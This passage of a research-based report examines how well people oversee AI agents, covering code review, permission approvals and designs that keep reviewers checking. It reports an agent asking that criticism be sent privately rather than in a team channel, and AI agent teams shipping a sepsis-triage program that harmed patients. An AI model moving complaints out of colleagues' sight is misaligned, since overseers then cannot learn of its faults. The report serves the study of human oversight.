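Workers followed the AI less when the specialist could see their AI use, and they did worse on the one measure the specialist was supposed to judge. They also weren't better at choosing which AI answers to reject. Almog simulated randomly rejecting 14% of the AI answers that workers in the private group had accepted. With those rejections, the AI's advice would have raised their accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3-point gain for workers whose AI use was visible.

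Almog explains this with a simple model. Let p be the worker's confidence in her own answer, κ the chance that the AI is right, and λ the penalty she expects for relying on the AI, measured in accuracy. She switches when

p < κ − λ

With no penalty, she should switch whenever she is less than 85% sure. If she expects a penalty of 0.10, she switches only when she is less than 75% sure. She therefore keeps an answer she is 80% sure of, although the AI's answer is more likely to be right.

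The penalty may be much larger than that. When some of the workers later scored one another, each extra percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered a worker's score by about 0.36 times as much as an extra percentage point of accuracy raised it. A worker who expected that penalty would switch only when she was less than 49% sure. The scorers earned more if they picked an accurate partner, so they had a financial reason to ignore everything except accuracy.

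The model also covers bosses who like to see people using AI. λ is then negative, and the model predicts that workers will accept the AI's answer even when their own is more likely to be right. At λ = −0.10, a worker would give up an answer she was 90% sure of. Almog didn't test this case, but it may be more relevant to companies whose leaders have publicly welcomed an AI employee. In either case, the number of overrides is a poor measure of how carefully people check. An employer who rewards staff for overriding an agent will probably get more overrides, including bad ones.

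### How closely people read agents' code

Software development leaves unusually good records of how people check work. Developers submit most changes as pull requests, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before the changes are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

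By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label. Human review became less common and less thorough.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
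| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Workload explains much of this apparent growth in deference. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of careful reviewing and approved the rest.

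The AI label itself didn't seem to reduce scrutiny. He and colleagues compared AI-labeled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the doubling goal, labeled pull requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer between first review and merging. This wasn't an experiment, and some kinds of changes may have been more likely to get the label. The label also only marks the code as written by AI and doesn't give the AI a job title.

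Evidence from other companies and projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run AI projects. Pull requests with traceable AI use were less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. But people also commented less on code without traceable AI use. By June 2026, their comments per thousand lines of such code had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level, compared with 36% for code with traceable AI use. Some of the code without traceable AI use may still have involved AI.

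*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The AI-generated code may have needed more fixing, or reviewers may have been more suspicious of it.

The lowest figures for human review come from popular open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human involvement in the review of 84% of nearly 34,000 agent-written pull requests. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that no human checked is probably lower.

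Many teams now also use AI to review code, which creates a different problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), about 89% of developers say they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. This helps them catch false alarms but not faults the AI didn't mention, which they can find only by reading the code themselves.

### What a steady revert rate can hide

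At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, even though there was less human review. This could mean that the AI's code was good enough to need less checking, or that people missed more of its faults. The invented figures below, for 1,000 changes, show how either could produce the same revert rate.

| Situation | Faulty changes | Caught in review | Merged with a fault | Later undone |
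|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Better code, lighter review | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Same code, lighter review | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The company sees 20 reverts in all three situations. In the first two, 20 faulty changes remain in the product, and in the third, 60 remain.

The third situation can occur only if people revert a smaller share of the faulty changes that get through. That is plausible if fewer people have read the code, because it will be harder to trace a problem to the change that caused it. Some faults also take months to cause trouble. And developers often fix a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place, which doesn't count as a revert.

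The evidence on code quality at this company is mixed. With heavy AI use, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. The data don't show whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. More reassuringly, developers who had just merged an AI-labeled change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same code repository. But this check covered only fixes by the same author within 7 or 14 days, so it would miss a colleague's repair a month later. The records make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they can't rule out a slow build-up of missed errors.

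### Approving one action after another

Reading the code an agent wrote doesn't reveal everything the agent did. While it works, a coding agent may ask for permission to run a command or open a file. A bad command can delete data, and opening the wrong file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance. So people can review an agent's code carefully and still approve its actions without much scrutiny, and a study that measures only one kind of checking will give a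 misleading picture of how careful they are.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't seem to review agents' actions more closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve actions freely may have seen more go wrong, so the gap doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

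Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests that still reached them, rather than saving their attention for the few decisions left. The data are self-reported by developers recruited through social media and a paid survey panel.

Usage data from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, are consistent with this pattern. Users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. The developer site Hyrax reports a more informative test with dangerous commands, in which human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after handling 50 or more requests.

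Anthropic had a reason to highlight how badly people do, because it was making the case for a setting in which software screens the commands instead of the user approving each one. Still, one would expect the decline within a session if approving becomes a habit. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code has a human-sounding name but no job title, so a job title can't explain the decline.

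The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Hyrax. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in a single document, which is easier to judge than a stream of technical commands. Some rejections may not be responses to errors, because people also change their minds about what they want.

Users' habits change over months as well as within a session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. But Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a sensible use of their time.

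Whether this is sensible depends on what users watch for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who got into trouble with the agent may also have stopped using it, which would make the experienced users who remain seem more comfortable than people in general would become.

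### What happens to the errors people notice

None of these studies counts how many of an agent's errors people notice and then report, whether or not the agent has a title. The interviews do describe individual cases in which staff saw a problem, and fear of the software had little influence on what happened next.

Two bank branch managers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* described loan applicants who had gone bankrupt because of a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the automated system had failed to take these circumstances into account. Healthcare workers would have overruled the software, but the managers had few ways to record an exception or change the result, so when they spoke to customers they could end up defending decisions they believed were wrong.

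At the company Qadri and colleagues studied, an engineering lead told Team Agent in a team-wide channel to "stop talking". The agent replied in a private message that, "as a team member", it would prefer to get such feedback offline. The lead was impressed and showed everyone the message.

The agent's request would be bad for error reporting if people went along with it, because colleagues wouldn't learn from a private complaint that the agent was misbehaving. This lead was senior enough to find the reply amusing, but a new employee might have taken it as a rebuke and kept the next complaint private. The interviews don't include such a case.

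Telling the agent may not fix the problem either. Another participant described asking Team Agent to respond less. It answered "Sure", but the participant had no way of knowing whether or where it had stored the instruction. An employee who corrects an agent this way may reasonably feel that she has reported the problem, even though nobody who maintains the software has heard about it.

A visible teammate can also make people think someone else is dealing with a problem. One participant called this a "bystander effect". When somebody asked for help in the group chat and the agent reacted, human colleagues stayed silent because they assumed the request was being handled, but the agent wasn't helping. The same could happen after someone points out an error in a channel where an agent acknowledges every message.

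People who hide their use of AI have another reason not to report its mistakes, because reporting one would reveal that they had used it. Hiding AI use seems fairly common. Almog cites an experiment by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people who disclosed AI use lost some of their colleagues' trust.

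When asked about good and bad practice, 64% of respondents said a coworker should read and verify AI-supported work before passing it on, while 12% said the coworker should disclose the AI's part in it. Because the question was open-ended, the other 88% didn't necessarily oppose disclosure. A few did reject it, some because they thought AI use had become too ordinary to mention.

In one respect, an AI employee could make work easier to challenge. If the agent's name is on the draft, a reviewer can report a mistake without exposing a human colleague or admitting fault herself.

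## Role designs that could keep people checking

Dropping an AI agent's job title would not be enough to make people review its work carefully, because they also miss many of a plain tool's errors. Kropp, a researcher on the org chart experiment, told Rogelberg that companies can name their agents and put them on the chart if they actively manage the change in behavior that follows.

Several role designs could keep people checking an AI agent's work, but good tests are rare and the results are mixed. Interventions made people better at telling right advice from wrong in seven of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, made them worse in five and had no clear effect in six. An employer who tries one of the designs below should therefore measure whether it works.

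### A person who answers for the agent

Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with a human owner who is accountable for its work, setting minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions, and adopting rules for second reviews that don't let people skip the first one. They haven't tested any of these measures. Fuller, who favors managing agents more like employees, agrees that humans should stay responsible.

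Naming an owner is meant to keep a person, rather than the software, responsible for the agent's work. The company may need to make this responsibility explicit, because the Microsoft employees surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues disagreed about whether an AI should own outcomes. It would print the owner's name on the agent's work and state what she must check, which faults she must get fixed, and which errors she answers for.

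Naming an owner may not be enough to keep people checking. Managers in the org chart experiment were already responsible for supervising ALEX-3, and some still checked its work less well. Naming an owner could even backfire if someone else does the reviewing, since the owner and the reviewer may each assume the other has checked.

What the owner answers for also matters. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly simulated flights with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for something narrower, such as response speed, did not help.

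This is better evidence for accountability than the earlier study of airline pilots, whose performance did not significantly change when researchers made them accountable. It suggests judging an agent's owner by the wrong payments that get through rather than by how quickly payments go out. Checking takes up the owner's time, and she sends back some correct work to be safe. Someone who owns 20 agents probably can't check any of them properly.

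### Titles and descriptions that promise less

A title such as "invoice-matching tool" describes what the software does without implying seniority, which should keep reviewers from expecting too few errors. Describing travel chatbots as novices or professionals changed what people expected of them, but nobody has tested whether a modest title makes people catch more mistakes.

Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings about errors more directly in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. They asked people to imagine that they were clinicians and to classify tissue samples for an invented disease. The correct answer depended on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI offered suggestions but made systematic errors.

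In the first experiment, 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent, but stressing the errors did more to stop students from following bad suggestions. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later, when they worked alone.

In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced this copying. In the third, people who got both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people without AI.

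The exact wording may matter less than the first experiment suggests. Vicente and Matute cite research by Kim and Song in which people trusted an AI less after reading either its error rate or its accuracy rate.

An employer could still add "about one draft in 50 contains an error" to the agent's profile at almost no cost, but somebody would have to keep the figure current. Too strong a warning may also lead people to reject good work. These experiments were short, and a reviewer who sees the same warning every morning will probably stop reading it.

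### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who reads the agent's recommendation before forming her own view has nothing to compare it with. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that interrupt a quick decision and make people think. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people online. For each photo of a meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavor. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

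Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note on its confidence. Others, in the forcing designs, had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
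| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | no suggestion | 49% |

The forcing designs helped, but people still did much better on these meals without the AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over a 30-second wait.

Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right. An employer benefits from forcing only if missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

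People liked the forcing designs less, though the evidence is weaker than the study's summary suggests. They rated the designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but the differences in trust and wanting to use the system again were small and not significant. The evidence was clearer that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose review software by staff preference could easily pick the version that lets more errors through.

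Forcing also helped some people somewhat more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For other people the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups got much better at picking out the ingredient with forcing.

Later experiments cast doubt on how long the benefit of answering first lasts. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated the probability that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. Half gave their rating before seeing an AI's assessment and half afterwards. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses.

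In that case, 66% of the people who judged first got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. The people who judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% of them were right after that, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the group that saw the assessment first.

Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, which was wrong. The counts imply that another 32 settled on "medium". They seem to have compromised between their own reading of the evidence and the AI's answer.

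A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. People's judgments were more accurate if they hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong assessment. After they saw it, 31% of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether practice without AI has a more lasting effect. In its third experiment, which used the same kind of tissue samples, 197 participants classified 40 samples alone and 40 with an AI that always got one type of sample wrong. The table shows how often people misclassified that type.

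| Order | First 40 samples | Last 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |

People who had just shown that they could do the task made as many errors with the AI as people who had never tried it alone, so practice gave no visible protection. Those who hadn't practised kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made errors, so knowing that it was fallible wasn't enough to protect people either.

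These results are evidence against using a training month of manual invoice work as a safeguard. They are weaker evidence against having reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, as long as the company keeps that first judgment. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person should settle disagreements. They didn't test the last step, but it would stop the reviewer from quietly abandoning a correct answer.

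Judging first requires the reviewer to do much of the work that the agent was supposed to save her, so it makes most sense for a small number of high-stakes decisions.

### Planted errors

Reviewers rarely learn what they missed, so a habit of light checking can go unnoticed for months. An employer can detect this by mixing a few documents with known errors into the real ones and counting how many of the errors the reviewer finds. Wiles and colleagues measured checking this way, and airports similarly use software to add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

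Planted errors may also make people more alert, because rare problems are easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If an AI agent's errors are that rare, planting more could help reviewers catch the real ones. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI employee, and finding a wrong total in a budget isn't much like a visual search.

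The timing of planted errors could matter as well. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less afterwards. That would favor planting errors in the agent's first weeks, though doing so risks putting people off a system that is usually right.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often any one reviewer catches errors. If she finds 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The company also has to make sure nobody acts on a planted error, and it should tell staff about the practice, or they may reasonably feel tricked.

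### Paying for errors and pricing second reviews

In the model by Huang and colleagues, people check too little because they have less at stake than their employer. A reward for each error found would give a reviewer more at stake.

The closest test is Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, in which payment and instant feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected. Participants received both together, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

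Rewards for finding errors are weak incentives when errors are rare. Suppose that checking an invoice takes five minutes, 2% of invoices are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones she checks. She will find one error in every 100 checks, or about one every eight hours, so a reward of $50 per error comes to $6 an hour. If the company plants enough errors to make 10% of invoices wrong, she will find one every 100 minutes, and the same reward is worth $30 an hour.

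A company that pays reviewers for finding errors should pay only for errors that somebody else confirms, so that it doesn't reward bad overrides. Paying for each error also gives reviewers a reason to keep quiet about the fault that causes it. Paying more for the first report of a recurring fault would weaken that incentive.

Requesting too many second reviews is a different problem, and people request fewer when they have something to lose. In the org chart experiment, putting prize tickets at stake cut the tool group's requests by about half.

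The price did not make people good judges of when to ask. At companies without agents on their org charts, only 58% of managers in the tool group made the right choice under the ticket rules, not much better than chance. A price can also discourage reviewers with real doubts from asking. Employers can't copy the rules exactly, because the rules depend on knowing what share of the errors each reviewer caught, and an employer can know that only if the errors were planted.

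A less demanding option is to require the reviewer to write down what she checked and what still worries her before she passes the document on. This option is untested, but it fits the advice of Wiles and colleagues that second reviews should add to careful checking, not replace it.

### Someone whose job is to object

People find it easier to disagree when somebody else already has, as Milgram's experiments and the tests with several AI advisers showed. An employer could create that dissent by assigning one person to look for reasons to reject the agent's work.

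Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried a version of this in teams made up only of AI agents. In one task, a project-manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets.

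With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. They tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and when they found that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it.

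Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. They included a group chat, review by other agents, review by the manager, and telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one coding agent as safety lead and letting it change any file worked better. Averaged across models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with this design than with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points.

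The combination also did best in a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. It brought teams within a few points of a single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind. The safety lead alone had inconsistent results on this task.

This experiment tested only Claude models, not humans. It also measured how the agents chose between two goals more than how well they spotted mistakes, because a program that treats more patients catches more sepsis but costs more. Still, it is a reason to test whether one reviewer with clear authority does better than a whole department told to be vigilant.

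A person assigned to object has to be paid, and colleagues may stop listening to someone who objects to everything. A second AI system is cheaper, but a copy of the same model is likely to make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Set phrases for raising a concern

Junior staff often hint at a problem when they should state it. Airlines and hospitals therefore teach set ways of raising concerns. Under the "two-challenge rule", a co-pilot takes over if the captain ignores two challenges. Some hospitals teach staff to say "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", and finally "this is a safety issue".

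The evidence that such training changes behavior is mixed. In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of teamwork training for airline crews. Crews generally liked the training and often behaved differently afterwards, but the studies couldn't establish that it made flying safer.

In medicine, Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues taught trainee anesthesiologists the two-challenge rule between two simulated cases (*Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, 2009). The trainees challenged senior doctors better in the second case, but some of the improvement may have come from practice in the first. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). They randomly assigned practicing anesthesiologists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation.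 Those who took it before the operation did not speak up more than those who had yet to take it.

The leader's behavior may matter more than a lesson, as it did for the medical students whose surgeon encouraged them to speak up. A manager introducing an AI agent could do the same by asking for objections to it and thanking people who raise them.

With an AI agent, a set phrase could also trigger an action. A reviewer might type "I dispute this payment", and the software would freeze the payment, record her reason and notify the owner. The objection should go to a person, because a chatbot may argue back, as GPT-4 did with the BCG consultants. Nobody has tested such a phrase with an AI agent. The phrase would take little work to set up, but each mistaken dispute delays a correct payment.

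### Reports without blame

Employees have good reasons to stay quiet about an agent's mistake if they approved it themselves or fear the executive behind the agent. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, addresses a similar fear in aviation. US pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and NASA removes their names from the reports.

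The system has collected a huge number of reports, but without a comparison group, no one can tell how many accidents it has prevented. No published trial seems to have tested blame-free reports about AI agents. An employer that tried them would also need to plant errors or run independent checks, because the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of errors.

A company can reduce the apparent conflict between blame-free reporting and naming an owner who answers for errors. It can protect anyone who promptly reports a mistake, even their own, while still holding the owner accountable for known faults she leaves unfixed. Some careless reviewers will escape criticism as a result.

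### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system.

Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that to December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk.

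People who are allowed to override a system may rarely do so. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The low figure doesn't prove that officials are careless, because many of the ratings they accept may be correct low-risk ones. But an official who changes a rating needs another person to validate the change, so agreeing is easier.

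Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate human supervision. A company could provide the required override button and still have reviewers who hardly ever press it.

### Redesigning an invoice agent

Suppose Heath Ledger, the invented accounts agent, handles 1,000 invoices a month, 100 of them for more than $10,000, and about 2% of its memos contain an error.

The company first renames the AI agent "invoice-matching tool" and prints the error rate on every memo. The accountant who approves an invoice is responsible for that payment, and the accounts manager is responsible for recurring faults. Neither gets credit for speed.

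For the 100 large invoices, the accountant opens the original and enters the vendor, the amount and her own decision before the software shows her its memo. If the two disagree, a second accountant sees both answers without knowing which one came from the software. The smaller invoices go through ordinary review, because deciding on all 1,000 before seeing the memos would use up most of the time the software saves.

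Each month the company adds 20 invented large invoices with known errors, and the payment system blocks them automatically. Judging all 120 invoices first takes eight hours a month, at four minutes each. A "dispute" button freezes a payment and sends the accountant's reason to the manager. The accountant can report her own past mistakes without penalty and gets a small bonus for being the first to report a recurring fault.

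After five months the company will have planted 100 errors. If the accountants have found 60 of them, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to show whether review is working at all.

A test with 20 planted errors a month isn't precise enough to show whether the new name helped. In the org chart experiment, managers found 37% of the errors under one label and 30% under the other. Detecting a difference that large would take about 700 planted errors with each name, or nearly six years at 20 a month. A large bank with hundreds of reviewers could run the same test in a few weeks.

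Nobody has tested this combination of designs. The table sets out the evidence for each part, along with the alternatives this company left out.

| Design | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named human owner | Untested for AI agents; answering for accuracy helped students who used automation | Owner's time, and some correct work sent back |
| Narrow title with no seniority | Untested; warnings about AI errors gave partial protection | Keeping the stated error rate current |
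| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Tested; forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but in two later experiments the gain from judging first faded once people saw the AI's answer | Much of the time the agent saves |
| Practice without the AI | Tested; no protection in one experiment | Training time |
| Planted errors | Proven as a measure; untested as a way to make reviewers of AI work more careful | Extra reviews, and resentment if kept secret |
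| Rewards for errors found | Partly tested; payment with instant feedback helped on puzzles | Trivial reports, and faults left unfixed |
| Price on second reviews | Tested; cut requests by about half, with unknown effects on the finished work | Some justified requests lost |
| Person or system assigned to object | Untested for people reviewing an agent; a safety lead helped teams of AI agents | Salary, or a second system with the same blind spots |
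| Set phrases | Untested for AI agents; mixed results in medicine | Delays from mistaken disputes |
| Blame-free error reports | Untested for AI agents; long use in aviation without a comparison group | Some careless reviewers escape criticism |
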